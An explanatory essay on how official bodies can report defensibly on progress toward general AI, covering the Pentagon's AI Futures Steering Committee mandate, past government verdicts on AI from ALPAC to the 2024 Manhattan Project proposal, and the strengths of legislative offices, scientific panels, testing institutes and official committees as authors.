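# How a government body can report defensibly on progress toward general AI

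## What an official report on general AI is and who has been asked to write one

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A chess program or a tumour detector is narrow because it does only one job. In an official report on general AI, a government body tells a legislature, a minister or the public how far AI has come toward that level and what may follow. Such reports are a form of technology assessment, which advises a legislature or government on what a technology can do and may lead to, usually without recommending one policy. They are harder to write than most assessments because experts disagree about what counts as general AI, and the companies that sell the systems hold much of the best evidence.

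### The report that Congress ordered

The US Congress ordered one such report, due by 31 January 2027, in Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. The act, passed into law in December 2025, is the yearly law that sets policy for the US military. The section's full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI law. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet at least once every three months.

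Its members are very senior people with other jobs. Two of them chair it jointly: the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the military's second-highest officer, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense. It also includes the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The Secretary may add others from the department and from defence innovation centres, but Congress did not reserve a seat for an independent scientist.

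The committee has six duties. It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any existing ones, including systems that "approach or achieve" general AI. It must analyse the forecast path of technologies that could lead to such systems, including world models (which predict how an environment will change), software agents, chips that imitate neurons, and the infrastructure to run AI at scale. It must assess the direction of adversaries' AI work, including any pursuit of general AI, and work out defences. It must also examine how the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI affects commanders, and develop a strategy for that use with guardrails, ways for people to override the systems, resource needs and measurable goals. The Deputy Secretary must send Congress the findings in unclassified form, with a classified annex if needed, and must publish the unclassified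 part. The committee's authority lapses at the end of 2027.

This goes well beyond technology assessment. The officials who judge how near general AI is must also write the plan for adopting it.

Congress used the term "artificial general intelligence" four times in the section but never defined it. The section defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", and the second term matters only for choosing the committee's members. The word "existing" is also ambiguous. The committee's remit includes every stronger model of 2026 if "existing" means as of December 2025, but only systems that nobody has built if it means as of the day of the report.

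*S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025), the Senate bill from which the section grew, did define its subject, as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". It also proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Congress kept most of the duties but dropped the committee's name and the definition. It also changed the central task from analyzing the "current trajectory" of AI models to analyzing their "forecasted trajectory". Analysts can measure a current trajectory, at least in part, but a forecast also needs an argument that the trend will hold.

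Readers have supplied their own definitions. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's description, which requires a system to match people at any task, whereas Rounds had written "most". Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, took the common meaning to be AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thinking. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, covers Section 1535 in one sentence that does not mention general AI.

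### Whether the committee has met

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material as of 30 June 2026 showing that the Pentagon had set up the committee by the deadline or that the committee had held a first meeting. The Pentagon has no duty to announce either event, so its silence is weak evidence that they did not happen. No public statement or finding from the committee appears to have followed by early December. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. His office published the letter as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

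There are reasons to expect a thin report. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee might meet only three or four times before the deadline, that Congress gave it no staff or budget, and that busy principals may hand the drafting to subordinates with less authority. The Pentagon also seems to have little spare capacity. The office that oversees its responsible use of AI had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The committee must also report on general AI about four months before the department's standard framework for assessing AI models is due. Section 1533 of the same law gives a separate team until June 2027 to produce that framework and until January 2028 to assess the major systems in use.

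Readers of the January report will also need to watch its vocabulary, because "super intelligence" in an official document may refer to quite ordinary software. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, though some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. By mid-November the Pentagon had renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but the department said the mission had not changed (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026).

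### Other reports that lawmakers have proposed

Section 1535 is law, but several similar requests are only proposals, most of them about China. In March 2026 With Honor Action (2026), a group that endorses bipartisan national security bills, asked members of the Senate Armed Services Committee to add an assessment of general AI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. Under its draft, the Pentagon would name the most important Chinese organisations, researchers, data centres and energy projects, compare China's progress with that of US companies, and judge how well the United States could detect advanced projects. The draft defines general AI, but the definition includes any system that the Secretary of Defense designates as such because of its strategic importance, so an official could decide that a system qualifies just by designating it.

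Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill by mid-October. It is unclear whether either version includes the With Honor text. Moylan's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed a recurring Commerce Department report on China's advanced AI capabilities. Dang reports in *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* that a draft House bill would give the State Department 180 days to compare Chinese systems with American ones.

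### The basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, numbers that a computer adjusts during training on large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model can lose that label within months without changing.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip running at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day. Ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Training compute measures only what went into a model, so claims about what the model can do need separate evidence.

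That evidence often comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Like a good exam mark, a high benchmark score shows that a system can do the tasks it was tested on, but it does not establish how far that skill carries over to a job.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps. Software around the model lets it take actions such as running a program, searching the web or editing a file. The model receives the result of each action and picks the next one, repeating this until it finishes or reaches a limit. An agent's results depend on the model, the software, and the time and money allowed, so two competent testers can get different results from the same model.

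### What makes a finding defensible

A finding is defensible if readers can trace its evidence, its strength matches that evidence, and the report states what would show the finding to be wrong.

In a hypothetical test, a government institute gives a model 50 programming tasks, each about a day's work for a skilled person, and the model finishes 30. The success rate is 60%, but with only 50 tasks the margin of sampling error is about 14 percentage points either way. An official could defensibly write that the model can finish between just under half and three-quarters of programming tasks like these. The official would need to cite the institute's test, with its date and its limits on time and tools, and state what result would overturn the claim, such as a success rate below 40% on 200 new tasks of the same kind.

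If the official instead writes that AI can do a day's skilled work, that is hype, a claim of more progress than the evidence supports. It leaves out the 20 failures and doesn't mention that the work was programming. Writing that AI still cannot handle a day's work and remains far from general AI is dismissal, a claim of less progress than the evidence supports. It ignores the 30 successes, and the test provides no evidence of how far away general AI is.

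Writers can make either error whatever they think of AI, since people who fear the technology can hype it and people who build it can dismiss it. A cautious tone does not prevent these errors either, because saying "it is too early to tell" understates what is known wherever good measurements exist.

### What each error costs

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), proposed in June 2026, would have the Pentagon's AI chief study whether the department should run its own central, highly secure project to develop general AI. The study would cover the project's size, location, staff, security and geopolitical effects. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment, but the proposal provides a concrete test case. Suppose a Secretary of Defense must one day decide whether to start such a project, and has an official report on how near general AI is.

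If the report exaggerates progress, the Secretary builds too early and commits money, chips and scarce engineers to a sealed site for a system that does not arrive. Rival governments, who can read the public version, may start their own projects in response, and fewer people will believe the next official warning. If the report wrongly dismisses progress, the Secretary does not build, and general AI arrives while the department has no site, no cleared staff and no practised way to protect a model's weights from theft. A milder surprise has already happened. In the March letter, Banks wrote that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had caught much of the national security community off guard in 2025.

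Arithmetic shows why an author should not lean toward the error that seems less harmful. Let *p* be the probability that general AI arrives within the planning period, *C* the cost of building unnecessarily, and *L* the loss from being unprepared. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C* from building and *pL* from waiting. The Secretary should build when *pL* is larger, which is when *p* is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). If being unprepared is nine times as bad as building unnecessarily, the cut-off is 10%.

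Suppose the evidence supports 5%, but the authors write 15% to be on the safe side. The Secretary then builds, at an expected cost of 0.95*C*, when waiting would have cost 0.45*C*. The cut-off already accounted for the cost of being late, so the authors have counted it twice. Now suppose the evidence supports 15%, but the authors write 5% because they fear ridicule. The Secretary waits, at an expected cost of 1.35*C*, when building would have cost 0.85*C*. In both cases, reporting the number the evidence supports would have led to the better choice. It is for the Secretary to judge how much worse one error is than the other, as part of the decision.

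That separation will be hard to keep in the Pentagon, whose AI strategy, as Kraus quotes it, holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That policy preference is open to argument, but if it biased the findings of a report, it would do the damage shown in the arithmetic above.

### Three questions inside one

To conclude that a system "approaches" general AI, an official has to answer three questions: what AI systems can do now, how fast that is changing, and when they will cross a named threshold. Reports often fail to separate these questions, and so do the people who request them. Banks, for example, asked how large the Pentagon currently estimates the gap between US and Chinese models to be, whether AI that does AI research could cause a rapid rise in capability, and how the United States would know if China were close to that point.

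Claims about what AI can do now, how fast it is improving and when it will reach a threshold need different evidence. Tests on existing systems can show what AI does now, and more tests will help if the answer is in doubt. Measuring speed requires the same test at several dates, because a single result gives no rate, and if the test changed, part of the apparent progress may come from that change. Predicting a date requires a definition of the threshold, a measured trend toward it and a reason to think the trend will continue. An official can therefore be nearly certain about present abilities, fairly sure about recent speed and quite unsure about the date in the same report.

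Much hype comes from treating a record score today as evidence of when general AI will arrive. People who dismiss AI progress often conclude, from experts' failure to agree on a date, that present systems need no attention. The date can also change with the definition, even if the systems stay the same. General AI arrives no sooner under IBM's "any task" than under Rounds's "most cognitive tasks", and perhaps years later, because one persistent weakness is enough to keep a system from meeting IBM's definition.

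## How earlier official verdicts on AI turned out

Governments have asked for verdicts on AI since the 1960s, and enough time has passed to judge some of them. The six below range from a 1966 report on machine translation to a 2024 call for a crash programme on general AI. They show which steps in the reasoning tend to fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often official reports go wrong, because people remember these cases for the money or controversy that followed.

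### Machine translation, 1966

In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had paid for about a decade of research on computer translation, and they wanted to know what to fund next.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) first defined machine translation as a computer producing useful text with no human translation or editing. By that standard, the committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and wrote that "none is in immediate prospect".

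ALPAC's evidence was good. Researchers at the American Institutes for Research had given readers the same Russian documents in human translation and in raw machine output. In physics, readers of the machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing narrowed the gap but eliminated the savings, as the Air Force spent about $36 per 1,000 Russian words on edited machine translation, compared with $33 for human translators on contract. ALPAC also printed four systems' translations of one article on space biology alongside sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM. The 1954 sentences read better because the demonstration had used simple or selected text.

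The committee was less careful about the future. It thought a quick success "very unlikely", which its evidence supported, but later wrote that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". That could mean that nobody could predict the date, or that success was far off. Victor Yngve of MIT, whose views the committee printed, agreed with it about existing systems but was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day. He wrote that it was "anybody's guess" when the necessary knowledge would arrive.

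Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, saw that officials might take the report as a reason to end support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. ALPAC wanted that support to continue, so Brooks attached a letter with an estimate that the research needed $2.5 million to $3 million a year. By the time Nelson (1967) covered the report for *Science*, only a few US institutions had machine translation projects. Pangeanic, a translation company, considers the report's impact exaggerated because some projects continued, including one at Wayne State University.

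ALPAC's judgement of the systems of its day was largely sound. Nine years later, Locke (1975) wrote in *Machine Translation* that computers still could not predict meaning. But narrow uses arrived sooner than the report's more pessimistic readers expected. From 1977, a Canadian system called Météo translated public weather forecasts. Hutchins (1996) judged that some of ALPAC's appendices had as much impact as the report itself, especially John Carroll's study of how to evaluate translations.

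ALPAC's weakest step was its estimate of the need for translation. It counted translators, found more of them than jobs, and concluded that there was no shortage. One government programme received requests for five times as many free translations as it could supply, but the committee dismissed this because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". ALPAC had measured demand at 1964 prices. Computers later made translation almost free, and people now translate messages, menus and web pages that nobody would have paid a translator to translate.

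### The Lighthill report, 1973

Brian Flowers, head of Britain's Science Research Council, needed help deciding which AI projects to fund, so he asked an outsider, Sir James Lighthill, who was famous for his work on the motion of fluids. Lighthill acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence* that he would describe only "how AI appears to a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion. He thought this might help other lay people prepare to study specialist reports.

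Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and work on robots and general problem-solving that was supposed to connect the other two. He saw some value in the automation and the brain models but very little in the connecting work. He concluded that no part of the field had had the impact its researchers had promised, and he attributed much of the trouble to the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. With 30 legal moves at each turn, a chess program that looks ten turns ahead faces 30<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, sequences.

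The council cut its support, and for the next decade British AI research survived at only a few universities.

To its credit, the council published objections along with the report. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) includes a reply by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and comments by Roger Needham, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Donald Michie. Sutherland defended the connecting work as basic research in its own right. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, defended it too. He argued that Lighthill's three categories left out the subject AI researchers thought they were studying, which was how problems can be solved at all, whether by brains or by machines. McCarthy also noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had named many authors but cited none of their papers, so a reader who doubted a judgement had no way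 to trace it.

Lighthill was right that researchers had promised too much, and the combinatorial explosion was real. But he had no evidence on how well faster computers and better methods could cope with it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, largely by searching very fast. The council also relied too heavily on Lighthill's report, treating it as the verdict when he had offered it as a layman's preparation for specialist advice.

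### Japan's Fifth Generation programme, 1982

Britain next changed course in response to an official error in the opposite direction, this time toward optimism. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason with knowledge and converse with people in ordinary language. The planners based the programme on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. They wanted parallel machines that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, and a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary that would do 90% of the work and leave the rest to people.

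Rival governments took the plan seriously. Britain started its Alvey programme in 1983, reviving much of the research that had declined after the Lighthill report. The United States and the European Community also started large programmes.

The main programme ended in 1992, after spending about ¥54 billion. It had trained many researchers and built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but few companies wanted the machines. It had not built the planned computers that could converse or translate. Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become faster and cheaper, and logic programming had not led to general reasoning.

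The planners had acted as if meeting a measurable engineering target would also achieve the larger goal. Their numbers and deadline were still useful, because by 1992 anyone could see which promises had failed.

### Two verdicts before large language models, 2016 and 2017

The Obama White House set up a subcommittee on machine learning in May 2016, partly to advise on policy and monitor the technology. It held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information. The resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined general AI as a future system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Citing the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community", it concluded that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades". The covering letter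 called broad, human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years.

The council's own evidence was less settled. In a footnote to that sentence, it gave the range of expert opinion as 2030, then only 14 years off, to centuries away, so there was no consensus on "at least decades". Elsewhere it cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040. A 50% chance by 2040, spread evenly over the 24 years from 2016, gives about a 42% chance by 2036, which few readers would call very unlikely. The council had reason to distrust the survey, and called its predictions "highly uncertain". It also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, but that finding was equally a reason to distrust the council's own 20-year forecast.

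The report's list of milestones has aged much better. The council compiled it by asking researchers what would show that general AI might be approaching. One milestone was transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to master others faster. The council's example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and then quickly learned to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. By 2023 a single language model could do all of these. Another milestone, a robot as good as a person at the full range of household cleaning, was still far off. The council recommended that officials monitor such milestones and report on them regularly, but it set no dates and did not say which milestone would change its forecast.

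The forecast's 20 years run until October 2036, so it has not failed, but a reason behind it has. The council wrote that decades of attempts to expand narrow AI into general AI had made little headway. Researchers then used methods from narrow AI to build systems that could write, program and translate. Few people objected to the council's reasoning when it was published. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from an institute that worries about highly capable AI, quoted the "decades" passage and called the result "very promising", because the council had also recommended research on long-term risks.

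Three months later JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, gave the Pentagon a more technical answer. The Pentagon had asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that general intelligence would need. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON answered "Generally speaking, no". Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data, had transformed AI, but JASON saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". It advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on general AI modest.

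This was defensible as a description of January 2017. The trouble was that JASON treated general AI as a small research area with its own specialists. Those specialists were making slow progress, but the advance came from deep learning, which JASON had expected to affect general AI "only modestly". In June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models.

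JASON's choice of briefers may have influenced its verdict. Its listed briefers were nine academics, seven people from government and one person from a company, Peter Norvig of Google. Yet JASON found that, increasingly, only large organisations with big datasets and many chips could do cutting-edge work.

JASON came closest to the truth in an aside next to a photograph of a street musician. It noted that no machine could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the musician's bag, but added that a large enough dataset of human activity might one day let deep learning do so. Models that could hold such a conversation were commercially available by 2023.

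The same report contains hype as well as dismissal. JASON wrote in its summary that self-driving cars were "limited less by technology than by policy". In a later chapter, it wrote that their performance was only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions, and it expected military ground vehicles to need at least another decade of hard work. The later chapter was more accurate. Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

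### The call for a Manhattan Project, 2024

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. Nobody had asked it how near general AI was, but the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" general AI. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for the supplies they needed.

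The Commission held six public hearings, including one on emerging technologies, and heard from 59 witnesses. All 12 members voted for the report. But the recommendation includes no estimate of how close the United States or China was to general AI, no probability of success, and no sign Congress could use to tell that the race was unnecessary or already lost.

Its target also moves within one sentence. The Commission defined general AI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and then added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system as good as an ordinary professional at everything would meet the opening condition and fail the other. Congress could not have told when the project was finished. (The official text is the one to quote: MeriTalk, a trade outlet, has "usurp" where the Commission's text reads "surpass".)

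A commission whose job is to recommend policy may reasonably call for preparation before the evidence is complete. A small chance of a decisive Chinese lead might justify large spending, but that argument depends on at least a rough estimate of that chance. Two commissioners discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) the following February, but Congress does not appear to have acted on it. Harrigan's amendment of June 2026 would only have required the Pentagon to study a central project.

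### The faults that recur

The most damaging mistake was to assume that a judgement about current methods would hold for all later ones. ALPAC, Lighthill, the council and JASON all described existing systems fairly well, but their conclusions about the future also depended on the obstacles lasting, and they gave little or no reason to expect that. Japan's planners made the same mistake, but optimistically, when they assumed that the method they favoured in 1981 would be enough for the whole decade.

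Officials also treated one research community's opinion as evidence in itself. In September 2016, a panel of prominent researchers for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence judged that machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. The White House council cited the panel's report a month later, and JASON quoted it in January 2017. A reader of all three documents might have counted three confirmations, though much of the agreement came from the same circle of researchers. A consensus is worth reporting, but its weight depends on what the experts had measured and whether they reached their views independently.

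Most of the verdicts also lacked a date or a test for revision. "Immediate prospect" and "present signs" have no end date, so an official could keep quoting them long after the systems had changed. This matters more now because an official judgement can become outdated within months. The White House council came close, with a time limit and a list of milestones, but never connected the two.

Finally, the boldest sentence in a report was often stronger than its evidence justified. The council put the wide range of expert opinion in a footnote, and JASON discussed the difficulties of self-driving cars about fifty pages after its summary. Brooks's letter shows how hard it is to correct such a sentence later.

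The council could have avoided all four faults in 2016 by using the evidence it already had to write: "Experts' estimates of when general AI will arrive range from 2030 to centuries from now, and we have no reliable way to choose among them. No current system transfers its skills across many kinds of task. We will review this judgement every year, and immediately if a single system learns to translate between new languages and write poetry without separate training for each."

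## Choosing who writes the report and under what rules

The wording of an official finding depends on who can change it. An author who knows the evidence well may still lose an argument with a minister, a company or another government, and readers rarely learn when this happens. Access to the newest models matters as much, because an author who cannot test them has to rely on what their developers choose to publish.

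Four kinds of body could write a report on general AI. A legislature can ask an office of its own, such as the former US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Governments can appoint a panel of scientists, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A government institute that tests AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) or its American counterpart CAISI, can report its own results. A legislature can also assign the report to a committee of officials, as Congress did at the Pentagon.

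| Body | Who commissions | Who writes | Who reviews | Who can change the text | Access to models and company data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative office (OTA, GAO) | Committees and members of the legislature | Staff analysts, with contractors | Outside and in-house experts | The office's leadership | Legal rights to agency data, but companies mostly volunteer theirs |
| IPCC | Member governments | Scientists | Scientists and governments | Governments and authors together, for the summary | Published research |
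| International AI Safety Report | Governments at a 2023 summit | An independent chair and writers | Outside experts, government nominees, companies, civil society | The chair and writers | Mainly published research |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN General Assembly | 40 appointed experts | The members, with wider consultation to follow | The panel | Mainly published research |
| Testing institute (AISI, CAISSI) | Its own government | Staff researchers | Varies | The institute and the department above it | Its own tests, on models that developers supply |
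| Committee of officials | A legislature or minister | Officials and their staff | Whoever the committee chooses | Senior officials | Classified material and government contracts |

### Offices that work for a legislature

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members were tired of depending on the executive branch for technical advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees took expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". A legislature that asks AI companies how close they are to general AI is likewise taking advice from people with a financial interest in the answer.

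A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set policy for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and appointed its director. Any committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents, and federal agencies had to supply information on request. The director and deputy director could not hold other jobs. Congress barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its analysts had to rely on measurements made by others, though they could question them.

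OTA set out policy options and their likely effects without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, later wrote that members of Congress often don't want to be told what to do and would rather have a trustworthy account of their choices. Omitting recommendations also gives people less motive to attack the findings of a report on general AI, since someone who dislikes a recommendation has a reason to attack the finding behind it.

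It did not protect OTA from charges of bias. The worst dispute was over a study of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit the plan, and experts from the missile defence office and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's technical accuracy. OTA's director picked three analysts to review the study, and they commended it. Heritage replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. The reviewers may well have been right about the physics, but their support did not persuade the critics because the director alone had chosen them.

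Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, during a drive to shrink the government. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee in charge of its budget, argued that other agencies did the same work, though he also said OTA had "done a good job". Critics had also long complained that OTA was slow, since a study could take 18 months or more and arrive after the vote it was meant to inform. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office just by funding it. The House approved $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final budget included none of that money.

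GAO has taken over part of the job. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a dedicated science office that it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. Four senators, including Mike Rounds, whose bill led to the Pentagon committee, requested GAO's *A Framework to Assess U.S. Competitiveness and Inform Policy Options* (2026). GAO's analysts reviewed the literature, surveyed and interviewed experts, and met with 24 of them to produce a four-step method: choose an outcome that matters, choose indicators for it, analyse the data, and develop policy options. They did not rank the United States against China or measure any company's models, so the framework can help a senator organise an assessment of how near general AI is, but it does not provide one.

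The work ran from June 2024 to May 2026. GAO had expected to finish in 2025, according to the project's entry in *Framework for Assessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Competitiveness*, a listing by EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment offices.

A research institute in Karlsruhe has run the technology assessment office of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, under contract since 1990. Members from every party group help choose and steer the studies, and the responsible committee accepts each report before publication. The researchers have careers outside parliament, which makes them harder to pressure, though they still need the Bundestag to renew the contract. The all-party steering would have helped OTA in the missile dispute, because it gives opponents of a study some responsibility for its design.

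### Panels of scientists

The IPCC is the best-known model for a scientific panel. Scientists write long chapters that assess published research, and other scientists and governments comment on the drafts. The IPCC publishes the comments and the authors' replies. Governments then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, and authors attend to refuse any sentence that conflicts with the chapters.

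When delegates approve a summary line by line, their governments will find it hard to disown later. But governments can also remove accurate material that they don't like. When they reviewed the summary of a report on cutting emissions in April 2014, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. At a similar meeting on general AI, American and Chinese delegates would bargain over every sentence that compared their countries' models.

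Governments chose otherwise for the International AI Safety Report, which they requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and an independent writing team had "full discretion" over the content. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. Governments could object but had no veto. The writers considered the comments they received and used those they found appropriate.

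However, no government has to endorse the report. Bengio and colleagues list China among the countries that nominated advisers, but not the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The report also depends on Britain for practical help, as nine of the 14 people in its secretariat work at AISI. This dependence is a reason to document the writers' right to refuse edits, though it does not mean that British officials influenced the findings.

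Smaller governments can still benefit from such a report. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, as an adviser. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises the findings for Australians on one page. This costs far less than a national panel.

The UN has stricter membership rules for its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the General Assembly set up in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The panel may cover only non-military AI, which rules out much of what the Pentagon committee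 has to assess.

In a June 2025 draft, United Nations negotiators only encouraged candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest. In the final text, the General Assembly required full disclosure of financial, professional and personal interests, both at nomination and throughout the term, but it did not require the disclosures to be published. The panel's list of members includes their countries but not their employers, although some members come from companies and governments, as Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre notes.

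The rules did not prevent disputes over the appointments. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected to the "nontransparent" way the UN had chosen 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates.

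The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel had full discretion over the content, and no member had to endorse every point. Members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". This is an honest way to publish quickly, but readers can't tell which findings the members disagreed about.

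A government that cites both reports should not count them as independent confirmations, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report.

### Institutes that test models

Panels mostly review research that others have published, while testing institutes produce new evidence. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public overview of frontier AI, based on two years of tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and autonomous behaviour. According to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI tests leading models before and after release and shares the results with developers, who use them to strengthen safeguards.

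Early access can disappear quickly, and AISI's depended on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the developers. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Even this short interruption would have left an official report due in those weeks without evidence on the new models,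 which its readers would have wanted most.

The American institute was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

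Some people see an advantage in that arrangement, because closeness to the president could bring the centre attention and money. It could also let political staff soften a result before anyone else sees it. The rules now offer less protection against this, because in August the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*). It is unclear whether the change has affected any work on AI, but outside authors can't use a test result that isn't published, whatever the reason.

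### Committees of officials

Officials can see information that no outside panel can, such as intelligence on rival countries' data centres. They can order other parts of government to answer questions. Their departments also buy AI systems, so they can require access for testing in their contracts.

Departments that report on AI progress have to judge their own policies. Suppose a colonel drafting for the Pentagon committee concludes that AI agents are too unreliable for a planned use. The draft goes to the officials who approved the plan. The colonel knows they will read it and may soften the conclusion without being told to. When a department wants money to meet a threat, the same pressure can lead drafters to exaggerate the threat.

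Outside members can help, but only if their positions are secure. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the US government has dismissed hundreds of expert advisers since President Trump took office. An adviser who can lose the post over an unwelcome finding has much the same incentives as the colonel.

### Speed, expertise and access

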